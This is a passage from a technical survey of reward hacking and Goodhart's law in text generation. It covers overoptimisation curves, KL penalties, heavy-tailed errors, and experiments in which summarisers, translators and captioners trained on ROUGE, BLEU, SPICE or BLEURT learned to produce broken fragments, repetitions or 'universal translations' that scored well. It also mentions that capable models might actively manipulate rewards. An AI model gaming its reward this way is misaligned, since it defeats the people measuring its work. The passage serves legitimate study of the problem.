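Leaving something out can also be harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. A reward for the attic alone can reverse it, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, leaving rooms out is safe if together they matter no more than any single rewarded room. A metric that ignores fluency would fail a similar test wherever readers care about fluency as much as content.

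The robot has only eight possible plans because it either cleans a room or does not. A text generator can shift its probabilities by any amount, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that a metric that ignores fluency is hackable. But a hackable reward does not always do harm. Skalse and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

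*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee that covers only a reference policy and the best policy under a corrected reward. The corrected reward and the true reward never rank these two in opposite orders. This protects against ending up with a policy that appears better than the reference policy but is worse. The guarantee does not cover the policies produced earlier in training.

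### Outputs unlike any that anyone checked

Researchers can measure a metric's agreement with raters only on outputs that exist. A translation metric tested only on translations into German, for example, may never have scored a translation in the wrong language. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an objective may correlate highly with success at a task until a system optimises it strongly.

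Gao, Schulman and Hilton use answer length to illustrate the problem. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Selection then favours answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing very long answers to questions that needed short ones. ROUGE also gives longer summaries higher scores, which could mislead a learner in the same way.

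This differs from leaving out an aspect of quality, which can do harm among ordinary outputs. A model may already write some summaries that are rich in content but clumsy, and raters could compare these with the others before training, but they cannot rate outputs that do not yet exist.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

*Goodhart's law* is the usual name for such failures. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A later, more popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

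Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four variants. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for the metric also selects for its noise. In the *extremal* variant, selection leads into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, somebody's intervention breaks the relation. In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with different goals does so. The table matches these to the errors described above:

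| Source of error | Nearest variant | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise that cancels | none | the relation between metric and goal does not collapse |
| Errors that selection picks out | regressional | close if the noise is equally large for all outputs |
| An omitted aspect of quality | regressional, extremal or causal | loose |
| Outputs unlike any checked | extremal | close |

The omitted aspect fits Manheim and Garrabrant's variants only loosely, because they discuss its features in several places. When a goal has several causes and the metric reflects only some of them, they assign the case to the regressional variant if the missing cause behaves like noise, and to the extremal variant if it does not. The content-and-fluency example also has a causal side, because general writing skill raises both content and fluency among existing systems, whereas training raises content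 directly. In the corresponding causal models, the metric stops being informative about the goal, but nothing makes the goal worse. The decline in the example comes from the trade-off between content and fluency, which these models do not include.

The adversarial variant includes the *cobra effect*, named after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that finds a cause that had been constant or unobserved and changes it to raise the metric. Training can have the same result without hostile intent, because updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward, and warned against extending their results to models that could.

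The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law. The doubt is reasonable here, since equally large, independent noise slows improvement but does not reverse it.

### Measured curves of rise and decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as optimisation becomes stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the *gold* score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences to serve as *proxies*. They then used a proxy either to choose among a language model's answers by best-of-*n* selection or to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

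In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this decline *overoptimisation*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the following curves fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes the effect that later reverses it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, where the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* = 2, a divergence of 4, corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from more answers shrinks the gain, which reaches zero at *d* = 4. The reinforcement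 learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at *e* times that distance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-*n* curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

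One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. So the gold model makes mistakes too. The curves measure only the gap between two reward models and don't include any difference between the gold score and what people want.

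Independent noise cannot explain the measured decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, in which the proxy fails on outputs unlike its training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors depend on quality, because the features that raise the error may also make an answer worse. The two explanations are compatible, since such errors could become common only among unfamiliar outputs.

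*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred an answer. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and decline in quality are better established than the exact formula.

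### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The usual protection against such a decline is the KL penalty. For a single input, with policy π and starting model π<sub>0</sub>, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

If the starting model writes a certain summary once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model always writes it, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. If the starting model writes the summary once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8. With λ = 0.1, the second summary would have to score 0.69 higher than the first to offset its larger divergence.

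Kwa and colleagues explain that the penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy close to the texts the reward model was trained on, where the model's errors should be small. This mainly helps against unfamiliar outputs. It doesn't fix a metric that ignores fluency, although it limits how much fluency the policy can lose during training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on the model's distance from the starting model, with or without the penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

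How far it is worth going also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the qualities of the possible answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. If *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a prompt, the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

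Beyond a certain distance, only more data can raise this limit, and only slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the distance *K* grow in line with log(*pM*), since a larger distance risks overoptimisation. In their experiments, the highest gold score was nearly linear in √(log *M*). They selected or reweighted existing answers but did not train a language model, so the result still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

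*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about much more capable AI systems. It gives conditions under which nearly any objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough. Under those conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

### Rare errors of extreme size

The penalty can fail if a metric gives a few outputs enormous scores that they do not deserve. In this invented example, the starting model writes an output with an undeserved score of *s* with probability 1/*s*³. The trained policy writes it with probability 10/*s* and otherwise behaves as before:

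| Score *s* of the rare output | How often the policy writes it | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.0003 |

The reward gain stays the same while the divergence from the starting model shrinks to almost nothing. Average quality hardly changes because nearly all outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this case, in which the reward can rise without limit while the policy is no more useful than the starting model.

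Whether this can happen depends on how likely large values are. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of a value falls more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows, and in a *light-tailed* one, such as the normal distribution, it falls faster. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies can reach any reward, however high, while diverging arbitrarily little from that model. If quality and error are instead independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence raises quality without limit.

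Two public reward models appeared to be light-tailed in tests, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A policy that used the highest-scoring text found in a separate search 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points of reward at a divergence of 13.35. ROUGE and BLEU lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot produce the failure that heavy tails cause. But training on them can still lower quality if they omit an aspect of it, even when the scores are small.

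El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines the effect of further optimisation. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises this work using the correlation between metric and goal among the highest-scoring outputs. Optimisation remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier, the correlation approaches zero and then turns negative.

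These results assume that error and quality are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and concludes that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if quality and error are both light-tailed. This cannot be true of every kind of dependence, so light tails do not prove that a metric is safe. For example, if content is normally distributed among a model's outputs and each added point of content lowers fluency by two points, quality and error are both light-tailed, yet selecting for content lowers quality without limit.

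### What agreement on single outputs would reveal

Noise lowers summary-level correlation measured before training, but the correlation does not show whether the errors will cancel during training or whether selection will favor outputs whose scores they inflate. If the noise is equally large for all outputs, the correlation also predicts how much of the apparent gain is real. But in the example with uneven noise, a correlation of 0.52 does not reveal that quality falls once the threshold passes about 1. Detecting that drop would require examining the highest-scoring outputs separately.

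Whether the test reveals an omitted aspect depends on whose outputs the raters see. If systems A, B and C had the scores in the table on every document, their summary-level correlation would be 1. But several samples from system C alone could give a correlation of −1 if the ones with more content were already less fluent. Within-model agreement is therefore the better test for this problem, though it still can't detect a trade-off that becomes harmful only later in training, after the easy improvements have run out.

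Testing a metric on existing outputs doesn't show how it will score new kinds of outputs. A low or negative correlation with human ratings is a good reason to reject a metric as a reward, but a high correlation supports its use only for outputs similar to those people have rated.

Böhm and colleagues' argument against ROUGE predicts worse summaries only if we also assume that ROUGE's errors favour bad summaries, either among the model's current outputs or among those it will produce as it trains.

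## Experiments in text summarisation

Between 2017 and 2020, four research teams optimised summaries for ROUGE and then had people rate the results.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, cite an older case from the DUC competitions, which Conroy and Dang described in 2008. Developers tuned their summarisers to ROUGE until the summaries scored as high as human-written ones, but human ratings hardly improved.

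Three of the four teams used CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 312,000 news articles. Each article has a single reference summary, which consists of the bullet points the news site published with it.

### A ROUGE reward with and without ordinary training

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a neural summariser by ordinary next-word prediction, or *likelihood training*. They then trained two copies of that model further, one with a ROUGE-L reward alone and the other with a mixture of both methods.

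For the reward, the model wrote two summaries of each article *x*. It produced one, $y^s$, by random sampling and the other, $\hat{y}$, by always taking the most probable next word. If *r* is the ROUGE-L score, training minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

This makes the sampled summary more likely if it scores higher than the other one, and less likely if it scores lower. The learner therefore depended on ROUGE-L to order two outputs of the same model for the same article. The mixture combined this loss with the loss from likelihood training:

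$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{likelihood}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Likelihood training had more influence than this γ suggests, because γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses.

For 100 test articles, five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article:

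| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. ROUGE-L ordered only one of the three pairs of models as the raters did. ROUGE-2, which was not the reward, matched the raters on two pairs.

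The most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. A summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button started well but went on "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50, compared with 42 for the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article and 44 for the mixture's. Paulus and colleagues had blocked the models from writing the same three-word sequence twice, so repetition was not the cause.

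The formula for the score suggests why such fragments pay. If *a* words of an *n*-word output match an *m*-word reference, the balanced F-score is

$$F = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Adding *k* words, of which *j* match, raises a score of *F* whenever *j*/*k* is greater than *F*/2. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, extra words raise the score if more than about one in five of them match. Common words such as "in" and "the" may well match that often without forming a sentence. At a ROUGE-2 of about 0.16, one matching word pair in twelve is enough. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as a reward, and the summaries almost always reached the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence.

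Training on a mixture of likelihood and the ROUGE-L reward raised human ratings of readability and relevance by about 0.3 points each over likelihood training alone. Paulus and colleagues report no significance test, so this small gain is uncertain. Training on the reward alone lowered readability by a much larger 2.6 points. This pattern fits a metric that omits one aspect of quality, since ROUGE-L partly measures content but leaves out fluency, which likelihood training supplies. Relevance also fell under the reward alone, perhaps because broken text conveys less of the article.

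### A ROUGE reward and question-answering scores

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, looked for a score that depends less on shared wording. Their program removes a name from a sentence of the article, and a question-answering model predicts the missing name from the summary alone. The *answer score* measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the missing name, and the *confidence score* is the probability the model assigns to the correct name. Neither score needs a reference summary.

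They first tested these scores on the summaries that Paulus and colleagues had collected ratings for. ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) of 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance, compared with 0.33 and 0.31 for the confidence score. The summaries came from all three of Paulus and colleagues' models. Two of these had been trained on ROUGE-L, so its low correlations were measured after training had already exploited it.

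Scialom and colleagues then trained another summariser with several rewards. One was ROUGE-L alone. Two others combined ROUGE-L with both question-answering scores, one in equal parts and the other with weights fitted to human ratings (0.86 for ROUGE-L, 2.27 for confidence and 0.64 for the answer score). Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Answer score | Confidence | Readability | Relevance |
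|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| With ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| With combined reward, equal weights | 43.36 | 18.06 | 38.33 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| With combined reward, fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

Training with ROUGE-L as the reward raised ROUGE-L by four points but lowered both question-answering scores, so the summaries shared more words with the reference but were less useful for answering questions. ROUGE-2 also fell. It counts matching pairs of adjacent words, whereas ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so broken text loses more on ROUGE-2. Scialom and colleagues report that the summaries often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text.

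Readability fell by almost five points, much more than in the earlier experiment. This is surprising because Scialom and colleagues mixed likelihood training with every reward, an approach that had protected readability for Paulus and colleagues. Scialom and colleagues give γ = 0.5 for the combined rewards but no value for the ROUGE-L reward, so it is unclear whether a different weighting explains the result. In any case, adding likelihood training does not guarantee readable summaries.

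Readability was also lower when ROUGE-L had more weight in the combined reward. Both combinations improved relevance significantly, but neither improved readability over likelihood training. In a further test, also training the model on the test articles, without their reference summaries, raised relevance to 6.80, with readability at 6.89.

### The ratings behind a learned reward

Böhm and colleagues instead learned the reward from human ratings. They used ratings of 2,500 summaries, which Chaganty and colleagues had collected to make human evaluation cheaper by combining it with automatic metrics. This saved only 7–13%.

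The 500 articles each had five summaries. Four came from neural summarisers, including Paulus and colleagues' likelihood-trained and mixture-trained models, and the fifth was the human-written reference. Chaganty and colleagues set out to measure language quality and explicitly left the choice of content for future work. Their "overall quality" ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether a summary contains the article's main points or reports them correctly.

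The number of ratings per summary is uncertain. Böhm and colleagues report five, but Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three. The lower number fits better with their total of 10,000 judgements across two tasks, since five ratings for each of 2,500 summaries would already make 12,500.

Noise in the ratings is too small to explain the low correlations that Böhm and colleagues found for ROUGE. For overall quality, the variance between raters of the same summary was 0.28, as was the variance in average quality between summaries. The average of *k* ratings therefore has a reliability of *k*/(*k* + 1). A metric that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the average of three ratings, and about 0.91 with the average of five.

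Chaganty and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L on answers to questions. It agreed well with human judgement across systems, but the correlation across one system's answers was only 0.31. Of 1,455 different answers, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE-L below 0.5, while only 1.3% were wrong and scored above 0.5. Before any training on the metric, most of its errors were therefore low scores for good answers, which do much less harm in training than high scores for bad ones. High scores for bad answers were rare in this sample, but training steers a model towards high scores, and the broken summaries in the two experiments above show that it can find many undeserved ones.

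### Two tables of correlations

Böhm and colleagues compared twelve existing metrics with the ratings. They called a summary *good* if its average rating was at least 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the top two of the five summaries for its article. *Precision* is the share of a metric's top picks that were good by this definition, and *recall* is the share of good summaries that the metric found:

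| Metric | Spearman | Pearson | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.278 | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 0.297 | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| ROUGE-SU4 (word pairs with gaps) | 0.282 | 0.279 | 40.4% | 44.0% |
| BLEU-1 | 0.256 | 0.281 | 40.9% | 44.8% |
| BLEU-2 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| BLEU-3 | 0.317 | 0.312 | 40.9% | 44.4% |
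| BLEU-4 | 0.311 | 0.307 | 40.9% | 44.6% |
| BLEU-5 | 0.308 | 0.303 | 42.0% | 45.9% |
| METEOR | 0.305 | 0.285 | 40.9% | 44.4% |
| InferSent similarity | 0.329 | 0.339 | 41.7% | 46.0% |
| BERT similarity | 0.312 | 0.335 | 44.0% | 48.4% |

InferSent and BERT are neural networks that turn texts into lists of numbers, which can be compared to measure how similar the texts are.

ROUGE-2's precision of 41% is little better than random picks could achieve. Apart from ties, at most two of an article's five summaries can be good, so random picks could be right up to 40% of the time. The summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings.

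All twelve metrics compare a summary with the reference, but the reference is one of the five summaries, and it gets a perfect score on overlap metrics when compared with itself. Böhm and colleagues do not explain how they handled this, which could greatly change the correlations. Suppose a metric's ranking of the four machine-written summaries has a Spearman correlation of 0 with the human ranking. If the reference ranks first on the metric, the correlation for all five summaries is 0.5 when raters also like the reference best and −0.5 when they like it least. The reported values of about 0.3 could therefore depend heavily on how raters judged the references, so they are weak evidence of how well ROUGE ranks machine-written summaries.

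The learned rewards avoid this problem because they use only the article and the summary. In one design, a small neural network scores the pair after an encoder has turned both texts into numbers. The other design, SimRed, rewards sentences that resemble those in the article and subtracts points for sentences that resemble each other. Böhm and colleagues trained each design both on the ratings themselves and on preferences within pairs:

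| Design and encoder | Spearman, trained on ratings | Precision | Spearman, trained on preferences | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, CNN-RNN | 0.311 | 48.6% | 0.318 | 48.1% |
| Network, PMeans-RNN | 0.313 | 48.9% | 0.354 | 50.2% |
| Network, BERT | 0.487 | 54.4% | 0.505 | 55.6% |
| SimRed, CNN | 0.340 | 47.0% | 0.396 | 49.9% |
| SimRed, PMeans | 0.354 | 49.3% | 0.370 | 50.7% |
| SimRed, BERT | 0.266 | 45.8% | 0.325 | 48.5% |
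| Earlier method by Peyrard and Gurevych | 0.177 | 27.1% | 0.175 | 26.8% |

On summaries that Böhm and colleagues held back from training, the best reward, the BERT network trained on preferences, had a Pearson correlation of 0.531 and a recall of 60.8%.

However, the held-back summaries came from the same five sources as the training data. A reward could therefore do well partly by detecting which source a summary came from, such as the weakest of the four summarisers, without measuring the quality of the individual summary. Each source supplied only one summary per article, so the data cannot show how well either ROUGE or the learned reward ranks several outputs of one model. Chaganty and colleagues report that, in their experience, learned metrics have trouble with systems that were not in their training data.

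### Training with the learned reward

Böhm and colleagues then used their best reward to train summarisers. The first test was of *extractive* summarisers, which select sentences from the article without rewriting them. Five people rated summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3, considering how informative and concise they were:

| Summariser | Reward | Average length in tokens | ROUGE-1 | Human rating | Rated best |
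|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | learned | 85.6 | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70% |
| Refresh | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 83.4 | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33% |
| ExtAbsRL, extractive version | ROUGE-L | 94.5 | 41.5 | 1.66 | 7% |

The ROUGE-1 scores ranked the three systems in the reverse of the raters' order. But the systems differ in more than their rewards. NeuralTD trains afresh on each article it summarises, and it received a bonus for each sentence it chose from the article's first three. Böhm and colleagues set the size of this bonus by reading summaries produced with different values. News articles usually open with the main facts, so the bonus alone may have improved NeuralTD's summaries.

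ExtAbsRL's higher ROUGE scores probably come from its longer summaries. Böhm and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that ROUGE's balanced F-score rises with length for summaries of 50 to 110 tokens. This agrees with the calculation for added words, in which extra words raise a ROUGE-1 score of 0.41 if slightly more than a fifth of them match the reference.

Four of ExtAbsRL's 30 summaries also contained redundant sentences, and raters gave these four an average of 1.2. Without them, the system's average would rise from 1.66 to about 1.73, still far below those of the other two systems. Redundancy explains only a small part of its low rating.

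A second test compares the rewards more directly, because it used the same summariser for both. The full version of ExtAbsRL selects sentences and then rewrites them. Reinforcement learning affects only the selection, and the rewriting model stays the same. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
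| ROUGE (original) | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Training with the learned reward produced the better summary for 15 of the 20 articles, and training with ROUGE did so for three, with two ties. Böhm and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0057 for the difference in average rating. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few articles, but its size is uncertain, and 20 articles can't represent every kind of news.

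Length cannot easily explain this result, because Böhm and colleagues stopped the summariser with the learned reward from adding sentences once its text was 1.2 times as long as the reference. That limit is roughly the length of the original system's summaries. It makes the comparison fairer, but the system still used the reference's length.

Six of the 20 summaries from the model trained with ROUGE contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the model trained with the learned reward. If repetition lowered a summary's score by about half a point, as in the extractive test, the four additional summaries with redundant sentences would account for about 0.1 of the 0.45-point difference.

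The way ExtAbsRL applies ROUGE may encourage these repeats. It compares each newly chosen sentence with the corresponding reference sentence and gives a reward immediately. If two reference sentences share names and other words, the same article sentence can earn points against both. The learned reward was the difference between the whole summary's scores with and without the new sentence, so a repeat could lower the score. The experiment therefore changed both the source of the reward and whether it took earlier sentences into account. Using ROUGE to score the whole summary after each step would have helped to separate the effects of these changes.

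Both versions also made factual errors. One article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent Mayweather was late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The learned reward is unlikely to prevent such errors because it was based on ratings of language.

### Optimising ROUGE and reward models harder

The experiments so far compare finished models, so they don't show how quality changes as optimisation becomes stronger. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, measured this change. Its main data were 123,169 posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with a short summary by its author.

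Stiennon and colleagues chose not to train on CNN/Daily Mail, mainly because simple programs that copy sentences from the article already do very well on it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their labellers gave the dataset's reference summaries an average of 5.54, but gave the article's first three sentences 6.23. Correcting for the greater length of the three sentences reduced their score to 5.68, still slightly above the references. They examined 20 cases in which the references did especially badly. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. ROUGE rewards similarity to these references, so even a summary with a perfect score might not be good.

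Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on almost 65,000 comparisons in which a labeller chose the better of two summaries. They also measured how often various scores agreed with labellers about two summaries of the same text *by the same model*. This is within-model agreement, which the ratings used by Böhm and colleagues could not provide. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, and a supervised model is one trained on reference summaries:

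| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B trained on human feedback, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B supervised, CNN/Daily Mail | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

ROUGE matched labellers' preferences slightly more often than chance for summaries from the supervised models, and no more often than chance for those from the model trained on human feedback. Part of this drop occurred because the better model's summaries were harder for people to tell apart, but the reward model still matched labellers' preferences 62% of the time. On the news articles, choosing the longer summary matched their preferences more often than ROUGE did.

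Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation through best-of-*n* selection, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3B supervised model. They selected by ROUGE or by one of three reward models, and labellers compared the chosen summaries with the references. With ROUGE, the share of summaries that labellers preferred to the reference peaked after less optimisation and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell much faster.

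The agreement rates predict part of this result. If scores and preferences followed a joint normal distribution, an agreement of 57.7% would correspond to a correlation of 0.24, and 70.8% to 0.61. Selecting by ROUGE should then bring less than half the gain. But quality would also keep rising with *n* under that assumption. It falls instead, so the relation between ROUGE and quality must change among the highest-scoring summaries, even though the supervised model wrote all of them and was not trained further.

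Labellers from the same project supplied the training data for the reward models and judged the final summaries, which gives the reward models an advantage over ROUGE. If these labellers had unusual tastes, the reward models would have learned them. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by judging some comparisons themselves. They agreed with the labellers 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

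Optimising a reward model too hard also lowers quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model, gradually weakening the KL penalty. Human preference for the summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to what people preferred. One summary from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It still conveys the post's topic, a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, but in strange language that the reward model had wrongly learned to score highly. The final policies stayed much closer to the supervised models, with divergences of 14 and 18.

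At that distance, training worked well. People preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7B policy, the figure was about 65% after a correction for length. But both policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models on Reddit posts, so anyone choosing by ROUGE would have picked the worse summariser.

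Length remained a weakness of the reward models. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the new version higher only about 65% of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76% of the time. But the reward model detected changes in meaning that ROUGE can miss. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher in 97% of cases.

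These experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards. *References Matter* found that overlap metrics agree even less with ratings of newer models' summaries, so similarity to a reference is a worse reward for newer models than it was for the models of 2017.

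## Experiments in translation and image captioning

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a translation system trained partly with a reward for word overlap. The researchers considered BLEU unsuitable for single sentences and used a variant called GLEU. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, divides that count by the total number of such runs in the output and by the total in the reference, and keeps the smaller result. The researchers reported that GLEU tracked BLEU well over a complete test set, but this is again evidence about averages. In the Riverton bridge example, GLEU gives the accurate paraphrase 3/30, or 0.10, and the scrambled text 14/30, or 0.47.

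For English to French, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters scored 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the system's average was 4.46 before this training and 4.44 after it. Wu and colleagues suggested that the sample was too small, that the gain was too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU differs from human judgments of quality. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Quality did not fall sharply, perhaps because they combined the reward with likelihood training, as Paulus and colleagues later did for summaries.

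SPICE, an image captioning metric, breaks a caption down into objects, attributes and relations, such as "dog", "brown dog" and "dog on sofa", and measures how many of them also occur in human captions. Anderson and colleagues, who introduced it in 2016, reported a system-level correlation with human judgement of 0.88, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr, which counts shared word sequences and gives rare ones more weight. Siqi Liu, Zhu and colleagues then used both metrics as rewards in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr* (2017). Training on SPICE alone produced detailed captions full of repeated phrases. SPICE does not penalise a repeated phrase because it adds no new object or relation.

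Adding CIDEr to the SPICE reward solved the problem of repeated phrases, because repetition makes a caption's word sequences less like those in human captions. Raters strongly preferred captions from a model trained on this sum, called SPIDEr, to captions from the same model trained by likelihood or on a mixture of the older metrics. SPICE, which had the better system-level correlation, was therefore a poor reward by itself but a useful one when combined with CIDEr, which had ranked systems less well.

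### A text that scores well as a translation of anything

Learned metrics can mislead as training rewards even though they give credit for meaning instead of just counting words. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested several metrics with *minimum risk training*. This method samples several translations of a sentence and shifts probability towards those that a metric scores highly, so it depends on the metric in the same way as reinforcement learning does. One metric was BLEURT, a language model trained to predict human ratings from an output and a reference. Training on it led to *universal translations*, texts that get a high BLEURT score whatever the reference is.

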